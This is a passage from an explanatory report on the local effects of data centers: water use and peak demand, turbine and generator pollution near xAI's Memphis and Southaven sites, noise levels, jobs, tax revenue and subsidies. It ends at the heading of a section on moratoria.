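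The 50 MW site could use 465,000 gallons a day, about as much as a town of 4,200 people would use at New York City's rate. The city delivers about 1 billion gallons a day to nearly 9 million people, or roughly 110 gallons each. Spare capacity is an even tighter limit. Norwalk, Iowa, which has about 15,000 residents, reserves 650,000 gallons a day for new large industrial users, and one 50 MW site withdrawing 620,000 gallons a day would take nearly all of it.

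### Hot-day peaks

A water utility has to build its pumps, pipes and treatment plants for the busiest day of the year. Ordinary customers as a group typically use 1.5 to 2.5 times their daily average on that day. Data centers often have much larger peaks relative to their average, because they need the most cooling in hot weather, when other customers also use more water outdoors.

*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) reports that a data center in West Des Moines, Iowa, used 4.3 times as much water in its peak month as in its average month, which implies that its peak-day use was at least 6.5 times the average. Although it used little water in cooler months, it was the utility's largest customer in 2024 and 2025. The utility had announced in 2022 that it would consider more data centers only if they could greatly reduce their peak use. In Prince William Water's service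 area in Virginia, data centers' combined water use peaked at ten times its average in 2024.

Han and colleagues found the widest gap between average and peak water use in plans for an AI data center in Wisconsin. Its expected average is 23,000 gallons a day, and its requested capacity is 700,000, about 30 times as much. The climate is cold enough that the data center needs water for cooling at most 480 hours a year. Using air for the rest of the year lowers the average but not the peak, so a high ratio doesn't mean the data center wastes water. The town still has to be able to deliver 700,000 gallons on the hottest day.

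New water capacity costs roughly $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day, based on 17 projects that Han and colleagues reviewed. At that rate, the 50 MW site's 620,000 gallons a day would cost $6 million to $25 million. In Leesburg, Virginia, a technology company agreed to pay $25 million toward water and sewer improvements to secure about 640,000 gallons a day. Newton County, Georgia, is expanding its water system to serve industrial users and other growth, and expects rates to rise 33 percent over two years without outside funding. A water official there told reporters "we just don't have the water" after one data center asked for 6 million gallons a day.

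### "Millions of gallons a day" and "less than a golf course"

On the hottest days, the largest evaporatively cooled campuses can use the "millions of gallons a day" that opponents cite. A planned Virginia data center could use up to 8 million gallons on such a day, reportedly 30 times as much as the town's biggest current customer, a bottling plant. But that is a planning figure, and companies often request more water than they expect to use. By the heat calculation, a site would have to draw about 108 MW to evaporate 1 million gallons a day. Savannah's draft moratorium links such volumes to sites as small as 10 MW, but a 10 MW site would evaporate only about 93,000 gallons a day if evaporation removed all its heat.

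A 50 MW data center often uses less water in a year than a golf course, as supporters say, but a larger campus can use more. At Microsoft's average rate, a 500 MW campus would use enough water to irrigate about 240 acres, which is more than two desert golf courses. Comparing total volumes also leaves out how much of the water is drinkable. Drinking water makes up about 10 percent or less of what golf courses use, according to Han and colleagues, so a course often makes little demand on the town's treatment plant.

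Google similarly notes that US data centers use less than 1 percent of the water Americans put on their lawns. But data centers are concentrated in a few places, unlike lawns, which nearly every town has. A town can also ban lawn watering in a drought but may have no comparable rule for a data center. At a Texas hearing, the head of the state's utility commission agreed that legislators could consider requiring large data centers to have enforceable plans for cutting water use.

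### Why the river basin matters more than the national total

Han and colleagues project that data centers would withdraw 80 billion to 150 billion gallons of water in 2030 if they became no more efficient after 2024. That would be about 1 percent of the water that public systems withdraw nationally, and 4 to 7 percent of what their customers consume. Steady improvements in efficiency could halve those figures.

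Data centers' small share of national water use doesn't help a town whose own river or reservoir is running short, because moving water long distances is difficult and expensive. The same 465,000 gallons will be harder to replace in Arizona, given the cut in its Colorado River supply, than beside Lake Michigan. Towns in the same basin also share water but have no say in each other's zoning. According to county records for one Virginia project, raising its supply from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day would limit development in other places that share the water.

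Some companies try to offset their water use by restoring rivers or saving water elsewhere. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) counts 7.7 billion gallons replenished in 2025, about 78 percent of the company's freshwater consumption, through projects in 97 watersheds. Google's water use also reached a record that year, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Replenishment can help a town if the project is upstream in the same basin. But it doesn't add capacity to the town's treatment plant, and water saved over a year may not be available in August.

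### What Texas learned by asking

Texas requires data centers to answer an annual water survey, but most don't. The Texas Water Development Board identified 341 data centers for the survey covering 2025, up from 22 in its 2023 survey. About 17 percent had responded by the time of a House hearing, according to Texas Public Radio's *Most data centers won't share data about water use with Texas lawmakers* (2026). Inside Climate News' *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators* reported that the rate was still only 30 percent by August 26, and that officials couldn't be sure the surveys had reached the right people.

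The penalty gives companies little reason to respond. Failing to respond is a misdemeanor with a maximum fine of $500, and only local authorities can prosecute it. In September, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the board to penalize data centers that hadn't reported their water use, although the board had said it had no power to prosecute (Martinez and Ford (2026), *Texas could penalize data centers for not reporting water use*). Companies that don't respond can also lose access to certain environmental permits and state funding, but data centers already don't qualify for the funding (Martinez and Ford (2026), *Texas’ crackdown on data centers exposes limits of state law*).

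With so few responses, estimates of the statewide total vary widely. The Houston Advanced Research Center estimated that Texas data centers would consume 25 billion gallons in 2025, or 0.4 percent of the state's water use, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Audacy's *Texas data centers use 50 billion gallons of water* cites an analysis that found twice as much. Corning's *Texas lawmakers are still trying to figure out how much water data* (2026) reported that the state water plan presented to legislators in August 2026 had no projection for data centers.

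A separate, voluntary state survey in 2026 produced better information about individual sites. Eighty-one facilities reported taking in nearly 1.3 billion gallons, an average of about 44,000 gallons a day each. Inside Climate News reports 2025 figures of 29 million gallons for 12 evaporatively cooled facilities and 8 million for 45 others. These are probably yearly averages per facility, because if they were totals, a couple of dozen other sites would have to account for almost all of the 1.3 billion gallons. Facilities with evaporative cooling used nearly four times as much water per megawatt-hour as the others. A state analyst called the comparison "directional" because it covered only 57 facilities and those that answered may not be typical.

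Texas legislators may go beyond reporting in 2027. Governor Abbott wants them to require closed-loop systems and annual reports from every data center, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). State Senator Charles Perry promised at a Senate hearing on September 1 to end evaporative cooling, which would protect water supplies but raise electricity demand on the hottest days. A Google executive told the senators that evaporative cooling could instead use brackish water or treated wastewater from oil and gas wells. In New York, Governor Hochul's July order directs the state to check whether its water withdrawal program accurately captures large users' demand, according to the Rockefeller Institute.

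Even with full compliance, the mandatory Texas survey would leave gaps because it covers water sources and volumes but not cooling methods, and the monthly totals the board requests don't show the highest daily use. In counties without a groundwater district, a data center can also drill its own well and pump as much as it wants without local regulation. A town deciding on an application needs to know the highest daily demand as well as the average. North Port's August filing gave only the average for drinking water. Once a data center opens, a local utility can track its use without waiting for a state law. The West Des Moines figures come from the water utility's monthly reports, which list its largest customers.

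## Air pollution and noise near data centers

The outdoor fans that help a data center save water are also one of its main sources of noise. Most of its air pollution comes from burning fuel for electricity in backup generators, gas turbines near the site, or power plants hundreds of miles away.

### Generators, turbines and distant power plants

Most large data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. Operators run them only for tests and outages, so annual emissions are usually modest, but emissions are high while the generators run. Federal standards allow large emergency generators to emit about 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 50 MW data center running entirely on diesel would emit about 300 kilograms an hour. Tests emit less if operators run a few generators at a time. Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality has placed sensors around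 permitted data centers to measure carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and particles. One of the sensors is at a middle school in Sterling.

Developers install gas turbines, which can run around the clock, because a grid connection can take years. The gas-fired capacity in development to directly power US data centers nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189,000 MW, according to *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

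Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and react in the air to form ozone and fine particles. These particles can damage the lungs and heart and cause early deaths. Turbines also emit smaller amounts of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust by mixing in ammonia and passing it over a catalyst. Qiang and colleagues estimated that turbines without SCR at one site emitted 0.46 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, and those with it emitted 0.04. Extra demand on the regional grid produces about 0.18, so an on-site turbine can emit more or less than grid power, depending on whether it has SCR.

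### How permits count "backup" equipment

A new plant in an area that meets federal air standards generally needs a major-source permit if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. The permit requires the best available pollution controls. For hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde, the threshold is 10 tons.

Regulators apply these thresholds to what the equipment could emit, so they have to assume how many hours it will run, usually 500 a year for emergency generators. On that assumption, the 50 MW of diesel generators would count as emitting about 165 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, compared with 2,900 tons if they could run all year. Federal rules cap testing and maintenance at 100 hours a year but set no limit for real emergencies. Residents told that equipment is only for "backup" can check whether the permit limits its hours.

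### The turbines around Memphis

The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, began building its Colossus 1 data center in South Memphis in spring 2024. Thermal images later showed that the company had been running more than 30 gas turbines there without permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. In July 2025, Shelby County's health department permitted 15 turbines with selective catalytic reduction, which cuts nitrogen oxide emissions. The Greater Memphis Chamber described the turbines as a backup power system and welcomed the limit of 2 parts per million of nitrogen oxides in their exhaust. Opponents quoted by the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) said the county was still sacrificing residents' health for profit.

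xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2, also in Memphis, about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's regulator told the company in July 2025 that its turbines would not need permits. The regulator considered them "mobile" because each sat on a trailer and "temporary" because each would stay less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

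The first three temporary turbines arrived in August 2025. There were 27 by the end of the year, 57 by June 2026 and 69 by late July, with a total capacity of about 1,800 MW. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR). Mississippi had issued a permit in March for 41 permanent turbines, all with SCR, but construction delays kept the temporary ones in use.

In a lawsuit filed in April, the NAACP argues that putting the turbines on trailers doesn't make them mobile. Federal rules define a stationary turbine as one that doesn't move while it runs, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". The NAACP also calculated that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, well above both permit thresholds.

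On July 30, Mississippi set a retirement schedule for xAI's temporary turbines that lets some run up to five months past their original deadline (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). A September amendment gave most turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) until between March and July 2027. But permission for all the turbines with SCR expires at the end of 2026, so the cleanest equipment may leave first. Qiang and colleagues calculated that the fleet allowed to operate in January 2027 would emit about 16 percent more nitrogen oxides per unit of capacity than the fleet allowed in December 2026.

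### What instruments measured

Memphis paid for air sampling on June 13 and 16, 2025, before the Southaven turbines arrived. The city's *Area Air Monitoring Results* (2025) lists one 12-hour sample with less than 0.021 parts per million of nitrogen dioxide, the lowest level the laboratory could reliably measure. The federal one-hour limit is 0.1 parts per million. Mayor Paul Young said the tests found "no dangerous levels" of pollutants at any site, the Memphis Flyer reported.

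That result is reassuring for the places and days tested, but a 12-hour average can hide a short peak, and the laboratory did not test for ozone. MLK50, a Memphis news site, also reported objections about the wind direction. Chunrong Jia, a University of Memphis professor, separately modeled the turbines at Colossus 1 and found no threat to local air quality if the company's claims were accurate, according to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality*.

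Qiang and colleagues compared satellite readings around Southaven from April to July 2026 with readings from the same days and hours in the two previous years. After subtracting the change in the surrounding area, nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometers of the turbines had risen by about half. This was the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations nationwide. It extended downwind and grew as turbines arrived, and neither nearby power plants nor construction could explain it. About 116,000 people lived in the affected area, of whom two-thirds were in Tennessee and three-quarters were Black.

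The satellites measure nitrogen dioxide through the whole lower atmosphere, so their readings can't show whether people breathed air that exceeded the federal limit. Ground monitors could, but the nearest regulatory monitors for nitrogen dioxide were 25 and 28 kilometers away, outside the affected area.

Researchers also disagree about how much the turbines emit. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) estimated four times as much as Qiang and colleagues did from turbine models and operating hours.

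| Nitrogen oxides from the Southaven plant | Kilograms an hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Permit limit for 41 permanent turbines | 47 | Gauld and colleagues |
| Most that the first 27 temporary turbines could emit | 176 | NAACP complaint, converted from tons a year |
| Estimate from turbine models and operating hours, April–July 2026 | 216 | Qiang and colleagues |
| Estimate from gas deliveries, mid-July–September 2026 | 181–309 | Qiang and colleagues |
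| Satellite estimate, March–mid-August 2026 | 870, plus or minus 165 | Gauld and colleagues |

Part of the gap comes from a correction Gauld and colleagues made after testing their method on seven power plants with monitors in their smokestacks. The method underestimated emissions at those plants, so they multiplied their Southaven estimate by 1.78. Even without the correction, their estimate would have been 489 kilograms an hour. Their final figure implies at least 0.93 kilograms per megawatt-hour for turbines without SCR, more than twice what stack tests found for two similar turbines elsewhere. Either the Southaven turbines perform much worse than those two or the satellite estimate is too high. Continuous monitors in the exhaust stacks would show which is true, but Mississippi requires them only for the permanent plant.

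### What the health models estimate

Qiang and colleagues used their lower emissions figure to model how nitrogen oxides travel and turn into fine particles. They combined the modeled increase in particles with population data and research on how particles affect death rates, and estimated about 4.4 early deaths a year, which they valued at $49 million. The estimate was 6.0 deaths with a second air-quality model, and 8.5 with the first model and a newer study of that effect.

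These are statistical estimates, and no one can identify the people who died. They leave out ozone, particles emitted directly by the turbines, and asthma caused by nitrogen dioxide. They also depend heavily on the emissions figure. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, using the satellite estimate would raise the number of deaths from 4.4 to about 18.

In the main model, the turbines and the grid cause about the same total health damage per megawatt-hour from nitrogen oxides, sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles. The turbines' nitrogen oxides cause 3.6 times as much damage as the grid's, but the grid still uses some coal, which raises its damage from the other two pollutants.

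Installing selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on every turbine that lacks it would prevent 88 percent of the modeled deaths. On a new turbine, the health benefits take 9 to 10 years to exceed the cost, far longer than a temporary turbine stays at one site. But the turbine can keep running at other sites, and over 30 years the benefits are about one and a half times the cost. Mississippi has little reason of its own to require SCR, since 82 percent of the modeled deaths occur in other states.

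### What the court has decided

The Justice Department has tried to end the NAACP's lawsuit, citing national security and the military's use of xAI's chatbot, Grok. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the case but ruled that it couldn't dismiss the suit, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reported that four days later, the department filed a complaint asking her to declare that the suit can't proceed over its objection.

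On October 30, Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Stan reports that she found the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. The case can continue, but Brown did not order xAI to shut off the turbines, nor did she decide what penalties it might owe. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

Federal rule changes could still help other developers. Under standards issued in January 2026, new turbines can qualify as temporary for up to 24 months and face looser emission limits that don't require selective catalytic reduction. In October, the White House began reviewing a separate proposal for mobile turbines.

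### Decibels and distance

The decibel scale is logarithmic. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Two identical machines are only 3 decibels louder than one. In the open, sound from a single machine falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles.

Baltimore County's draft report, which put generator noise at up to 105 decibels, shows why the measuring point matters. Suppose the 105 decibels applies 23 feet from one generator, a common distance for equipment ratings. At the draft's proposed distance of 750 feet from homes, the level would be:

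105 − 20 × log₁₀(750 ÷ 23) = about 75 decibels

If the noise is 105 decibels at 23 feet, it would be 75 decibels at 750 feet, which is 20 above the draft's proposed cap of 55. The level at 750 feet would be 57 if the 105 decibels applied at 3 feet instead. The table assumes the 23-foot distance and shows how much a wall and a soundproof enclosure typically reduce the noise.

| Distance from one generator | No barrier | Wall that cuts 10 decibels | Enclosure that cuts 25 decibels |
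|---|---|---|---|
| 750 feet | 75 | 65 | 50 |
| 1,500 feet | 69 | 59 | 44 |
| 2,000 feet | 66 | 56 | 41 |

Doubling the setback from 750 to 1,500 feet reduces noise much less than a good enclosure does. Ten generators running together in an outage would be about 10 decibels louder than one, so a rule based on testing them one at a time could underestimate the noise. Air and soft ground absorb some sound over these distances, but wind and cool night air near the ground can carry it farther.

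Cooling fans run far more often than generators, so their design may matter more to neighbors. Halving a fan's speed reduces its noise by about 15 decibels. The data center would then need twice as many fans to move the same amount of air, which adds 3 decibels, so the net reduction is about 12 decibels.

### Low-frequency hum

Fans, turbines and transformers can produce a steady hum. Most noise limits use A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sound because human hearing is less sensitive to it. At 125 hertz, close to the hum of an American transformer, the weighting subtracts 16 decibels, so a 70-decibel hum would measure 54 and pass a limit of 55. House walls and outdoor barriers block low-pitched sound less well than high-pitched sound, so the hum can stand out in a quiet bedroom.

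Averaging can hide short, loud periods too. If a generator test produces 75 decibels for ten minutes and the rest of the day stays at 45, the 24-hour average is 54 decibels. A local rule can address this by limiting the maximum level as well as the average, with separate limits for low frequencies and nighttime.

In Southaven, an NAACP member living less than a mile from the turbines said she could hear them indoors and wore earplugs at night. Residents there filed a proposed class action in June over noise and home values, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reported that xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories".

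### What a local rule can reach

Local governments are mostly responsible for regulating noise. A city or county with zoning power can usually set minimum distances and noise limits, require walls or enclosures, and limit routine generator tests to weekday hours. A moratorium gives officials time to measure existing noise and hire someone to write limits that inspectors can enforce. Clay, New York, listed noise among the subjects of its one-year moratorium, and its county has committed $500,000 to study large data centers, according to the Rockefeller Institute.

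Local governments have less control over emissions. Zoning can keep turbines away from homes, but exhaust limits and requirements for selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and stack monitoring normally come from state or federal air permits. Shelby County is unusual because its health department issues its own air permits. Local officials can still comment on a state permit and place air monitors nearby before turbines arrive.

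A moratorium that covers only data centers might not cover a power plant like Southaven's, which stands on separate land from the buildings it serves. The ordinance would need to name power plants built mainly to supply data centers, and it still would not apply in another state. States can petition the federal government over pollution from a neighboring state, but two such petitions from Delaware and Maryland took about two years to decide, and a temporary turbine could be removed in that time.

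## Jobs, tax revenue and public subsidies

Officials who accept a data center despite its noise and exhaust usually want its tax revenue, its jobs or both. The revenue can be very large, but data centers create few permanent jobs for the money invested. Most of the large job totals in announcements include construction workers or are estimates from economic models.

### Construction jobs, permanent jobs and modeled jobs

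Stream Data Centers wants to build a $19.4 billion complex at STAMP, an industrial park in rural Genesee County, New York. *A $19.4 Billion Opportunity for Genesee County and Greater Rochester, NY*, by the regional business group Greater Rochester Enterprise, lists more than 6,000 construction jobs and 125 permanent ones. Permanent jobs are far fewer because data centers are mostly automated once crews have installed the equipment. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, estimates that the average completed facility has about 50 employees.

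Larger totals usually come from input-output models such as IMPLAN. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains how they work. An analyst enters what a project will spend and how much of that will stay in the region, and the model converts the dollars into jobs. It counts direct jobs in construction and operations, then adds indirect jobs at suppliers and "induced" jobs at the businesses where all these workers spend their pay. If a data center employed 100 people, its suppliers 60 and those businesses 50, the model would report 210 jobs, a multiplier of 2.1.

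The economist Michael Hicks objects in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that these models count gross jobs, as if every new position added a worker to the region. Suppose a data center hired 40 of its 100 workers away from local employers who couldn't replace them. The region would gain only 60 direct jobs, but the model would still count 100, plus the indirect and induced jobs derived from them. An analyst can also inflate the total by counting purchases from outside the region, such as servers, as local spending.

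Tony Howard, who heads the Loudoun Chamber of Commerce, cites an industry report's figure of more than 112,000 jobs "supported" by data centers in Virginia. "Supported" usually means the total includes indirect and induced jobs, so county officials can't treat the figure as a forecast of hiring.

### Counties before and after a data center

Companies tend to choose counties that are already growing, so a simple comparison between counties overstates data centers' effect on growth. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright tried to avoid this in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* by comparing places that received data centers, about 1,500 in all, with places where developers announced and then canceled 52 projects. Data-processing employment rose 56 percent in the decade after a first large data center opened. The estimates imply roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, and wages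 didn't change.

Canceled projects are a better comparison than ordinary counties, but some may have failed because the local economy or power supply was weak, which would make the successful sites look better. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, though the result is not favorable to them.

Hicks found no net job growth when he compared Texas counties with and without data centers. He estimated 153 jobs per data center in data processing, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It falls within the Brookings range, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hicks did find about 195 extra jobs in nonresidential construction.

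Two other studies found much larger effects. Yue and Zeng, in *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, compared counties before and after they got their first data center with similar counties that had none. Total employment was 0.9 percent higher in the first three years and about 3.5 percent higher later, or 3,500 jobs in a county with 100,000. The gains were in metropolitan counties, and the effect in less populous counties was negligible.

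In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) argue that before-and-after comparisons don't fully account for how companies choose sites. So they predicted each county's data center growth from its distance to long-haul fiber lines and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980, combined with the industry's growth abroad. In counties whose cumulative data center revenue grew about 2.7 times as much, total employment rose an extra 3.9 percent from 1995 to 2020. When they compared counties only within the same state, the estimate fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Counties with many educated city dwellers in 1980 may also have grown for reasons unrelated to data centers.

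A rural county would be safest planning for the permanent jobs in the developer's contract, and treating anything beyond them as a bonus.

### How a data center adds to the tax base

Local governments tax a data center's land and buildings as real property. Many also tax the equipment inside, though New York and some other states don't allow this. Loudoun County, Virginia, charges $0.805 per $100 of value on real property and $4.15 per $100 on data center equipment, Blue Ridge Leader reports.

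Servers lose taxable value quickly. Loudoun assesses them at a percentage of their original cost that depends on the year of purchase, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. If the percentage started at 50 and dropped by 10 points a year, servers that cost $100 million would bring in about $2.1 million in the first year and $415,000 in the fifth. A building assessed at $100 million would bring in $805,000 every year if its value held. The county therefore collects a lot of revenue while companies keep buying newer, more expensive chips, but that revenue can fall fast if they stop.

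Loudoun County expects to collect $417 million in taxes on data centers' real property and $879 million on their equipment in fiscal 2027, City Journal reports. The total is 45 percent of the county's tax revenue and exceeds all its spending outside schools. The county estimates that data centers need about 4 cents in services for each dollar in taxes they pay, compared with 25 cents for typical commercial property. Loudoun has cut its homeowner tax rate by about 40 percent since the early 2010s.

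*How are Data Centers Updating Community Infrastructure* (2026), by the technology trade group NetChoice, calculates that a typical Loudoun homeowner would owe $5,800 more a year without data centers. The estimate assumes the county would still spend as much as it does now, which is doubtful, but even half of the $5,800 would be a large saving.

Some Loudoun County residents worry about its dependence on data center taxes. Data centers supply 69 percent of the growth in the county's tax revenue, according to the *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) by Loudoun Coalition, a civic group. The group wants the county to use the "excess" to borrow less instead of adding programs.

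Howard County, Maryland, collected $552,176 from data centers in the 2025 tax year, up from $507,619 in 2023, according to the Howard County Council's *Council Bill 31-2026 Fiscal Analysis* (2026). Loudoun County, which has about 200 facilities compared with only a few in Howard, expects more than 2,300 times as much revenue. Under the Howard County Council's *S.M.A.R.T. (Strategic Moratorium for Assessing Responsible Technology) Siting Act* (2026), a new task force will consider removing Howard's data center tax credit.

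Data center tax revenue in Howard and Loudoun counties is a poor guide to what a first hyperscale campus would pay. Howard's revenue comes from a few existing centers, so it doesn't show that a moratorium costs little. Loudoun's comes from an industry that has been clustering there since the 1990s.

### Sales-tax exemptions

Most states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. At a 6 percent rate, the exemption saves a company $60 million on $1 billion of servers, and the company saves again each time it replaces them. Georgia, Virginia and Texas each report losing at least $1 billion a year to data center incentives, and 14 states don't disclose their losses, according to News From The States' *Many states don't report losses data center tax breaks, study says*. When Virginia approved its exemption, officials expected it to cost about $2.1 million in a year. The Commonwealth Institute's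 *Virginia data center tax exemption* puts the 2025 cost at $1.9 billion, and Brookings estimates $1.6 billion.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that sales tax exemptions for data center equipment aren't subsidies, because states ordinarily exempt business equipment. The principle is sound, since a sales tax is meant to fall on the final consumer, and a tax on servers would end up in the price of whatever businesses use them to sell. But a state still gives up revenue if the data center would have come without the exemption.

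The biggest data centers would often have come without tax breaks. Brookings found that incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale centers, where companies choose sites for power, land and fiber. Incentives equal 62 percent of construction investment in counties with colocation centers, which rent space to other companies. Tax breaks may therefore matter most for colocation centers, which create the fewest jobs.

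Some states have started to reconsider their tax breaks for data centers. Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium on the state's tax exemption, Arizona halted new tax breaks, and Virginia added a tax on data centers that will raise up to $1.2 billion over two years, according to Virginia Business.

The cost per job depends heavily on which jobs an analyst counts. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary* (2025) gives $42,646, which is the state's net cost of about $433 million divided by the combined total of 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operations jobs. Counting only the operations jobs raises the cost per job to about $264,000.

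### One project's arithmetic: Stream at STAMP

Local governments can also reduce a project's property taxes and accept agreed annual payments instead. These are the terms of Stream's proposal in Genesee County, as Barnhart, in *Let's Talk About STAMP*, and Orleans Hub's *Hearing on incentives for massive data center at STAMP shows strong opposition* describe them:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investment | $19.4 billion |
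| Tax breaks | $1.46 billion |
| Local payments, first year | $7 million, rising 2% a year |
| Local payments, total | $285.8 million |
| Permanent jobs | 125, averaging $88,000 |
| Tax breaks per permanent job | $11.7 million |

The last figure is $1.46 billion divided by 125. The 125 salaries total $11 million a year, so the tax breaks equal about 133 years of payroll. Including 6,000 construction jobs lowers the cost to about $238,000 per job, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished. For comparison, *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says* (Khalifeh, 2026) cites a watchdog group's figure of $1.08 million per job for 11 data centers north of New York City, including the value of cheap public power.

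Supporters can fairly reply that the project should be judged on revenue, its main local benefit, rather than on jobs. The county, the town and the school district would share $285.8 million over 30 years, which they wouldn't receive if the data center weren't built. Orleans Hub's *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers ‘generational revenue’ for Genesee County* describes how county development officials made this case.

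That argument is strongest if nothing else would use the site. But Stream would take about 80 percent of the power at STAMP, which could leave too little for a factory with more workers. Stream's payments also look small for the size of its investment. Everett (2026), in *Tuscaloosa County lands $3.2 billion data center*, reports $270 million in community benefits over 20 years from a deal in Alabama. That is $84 million per billion dollars invested, compared with $15 million per billion for Stream.

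The county development agency that negotiates the tax breaks also leads the environmental review, and it could earn $76 million to $126 million in fees if its board approves the project, according to Investigative Post's *Genesee IDA has conflict of interest in STAMP data center* (2026). This gives residents another reason to question the terms. Ashley's *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* (2026) reports that the landowner said in July that its $142 million land sale to Stream would go ahead despite New York's pause, with a closing deadline in March.

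### What a county gives up by pausing

Data center construction can provide steady work even though each project, like any in construction, is temporary. An electrician's career depends on the next project starting. Where data centers go up year after year, apprentices can finish their training and workers can live at home instead of traveling. Don Slaiman, an electrical workers' union official, told City Journal that the industry was creating "six-figure blue-collar jobs" in Northern Virginia and that it had worked with its workforce better than any other in his 40 years as an organizer.

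Developers also argue that a county that turns down a data center may have to make up the revenue by allowing housing or shopping centers, which need more services, or by raising taxes on current residents. Landowners gain from data centers too. One Loudoun owner sold 97 acres for $615 million, more than ten times what the land had sold for four years earlier, and the county received $4 million in transfer taxes.

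Howard County Council's analysts noted that a pause may delay a county's permit fees, review fees, transfer taxes and property tax growth. If a one-year pause only postponed a project with Stream's terms, local governments would wait a year for their first $7 million, but if the developer left for good, they would lose all $285.8 million. Tom Ballentine of NAIOP Maryland, a commercial real estate group, warned Howard County that a blanket moratorium sends a "negative market signal" that may be hard to reverse, The Baltimore Banner reported. Loudoun's early start helped it attract data centers for decades, so a county that misses the current round of building could lose later projects too.

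### House prices near data centers

Most studies find that data centers have little or no effect on average home prices, and some find an increase. George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) reports higher prices closer to data centers in Northern Virginia, and attributes them at least partly to amenities that attract both data centers and homebuyers. *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026), a Princeton student thesis, better accounts for the influence of such amenities by following prices before and after a data center is completed. It compares homes in Virginia and Texas within 1.5 miles of a data center with homes 5 to 10 miles away, and finds an average effect close to zero.

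A Realtor.com study of data centers of at least 50 MW found a 1 percent rise in home sale prices that disappeared by the second year (Marek, *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*). After three years, the number of homes for sale was 66 percent of its earlier level in areas with a new center, compared with 43 percent in similar areas without one. The difference may be because more owners wanted to leave or because buyers were harder to find.

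Brookings found that home prices rose 2 to 5 percent across the wider area, which helps owners but not renters or first-time buyers. These averages don't show how a data center affects the homes closest to its cooling fans. The National Association of Realtors' *There's no single data center effect on housing markets, NAR report finds* makes the same point about its own county figures. The City of Linn Valley, Kansas, warns residents that the Northern Virginia and Indiana studies it cites don't describe rural Kansas.

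### Why residents and officials weigh the bargain differently

Officials have to balance a budget every year, and revenue from a data center can pay for teachers or deputies without a tax increase that voters would notice. Residents share in that revenue only through public services and tax rates. Stream's first-year payment equals about $120 for each of Genesee County's roughly 58,000 people. Someone living beside the site would get about the same benefit from the county's share as someone 15 miles away, but would hear much more noise. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation, whose territory is nearby, isn't among the listed recipients.

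Most residents won't get the jobs either. Stream's construction workers would come from across the Rochester and Buffalo regions, and its 125 permanent jobs would amount to about one for every 460 county residents. This gap may widen as developers move farther from cities. Marek reports that large centers due to open in 2027 are a median of 34 miles from a major city center, and new ones are increasingly in lower-income areas. Officials there may need the revenue most, but Yue and Zeng found almost no wider job growth in such sparsely populated counties.

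Data centers don't automatically lower taxes for homeowners. In the Realtor.com study, tax rates near large data centers were about 7 percent above their starting level after the third year, while rates in comparison areas fell slightly. Officials can choose to pass the revenue on to homeowners. Prince William County, Virginia, counted on $549.7 million from data centers in its proposed 2027 budget, according to Potomac Local (2026). The county raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50 per $100. It also cut the real estate rate from $0.906 to $0.865, which lowered the average property owner's bill by $56 from the year before, according to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*.

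## What follows a moratorium: extensions, permanent rules, bans and ballots

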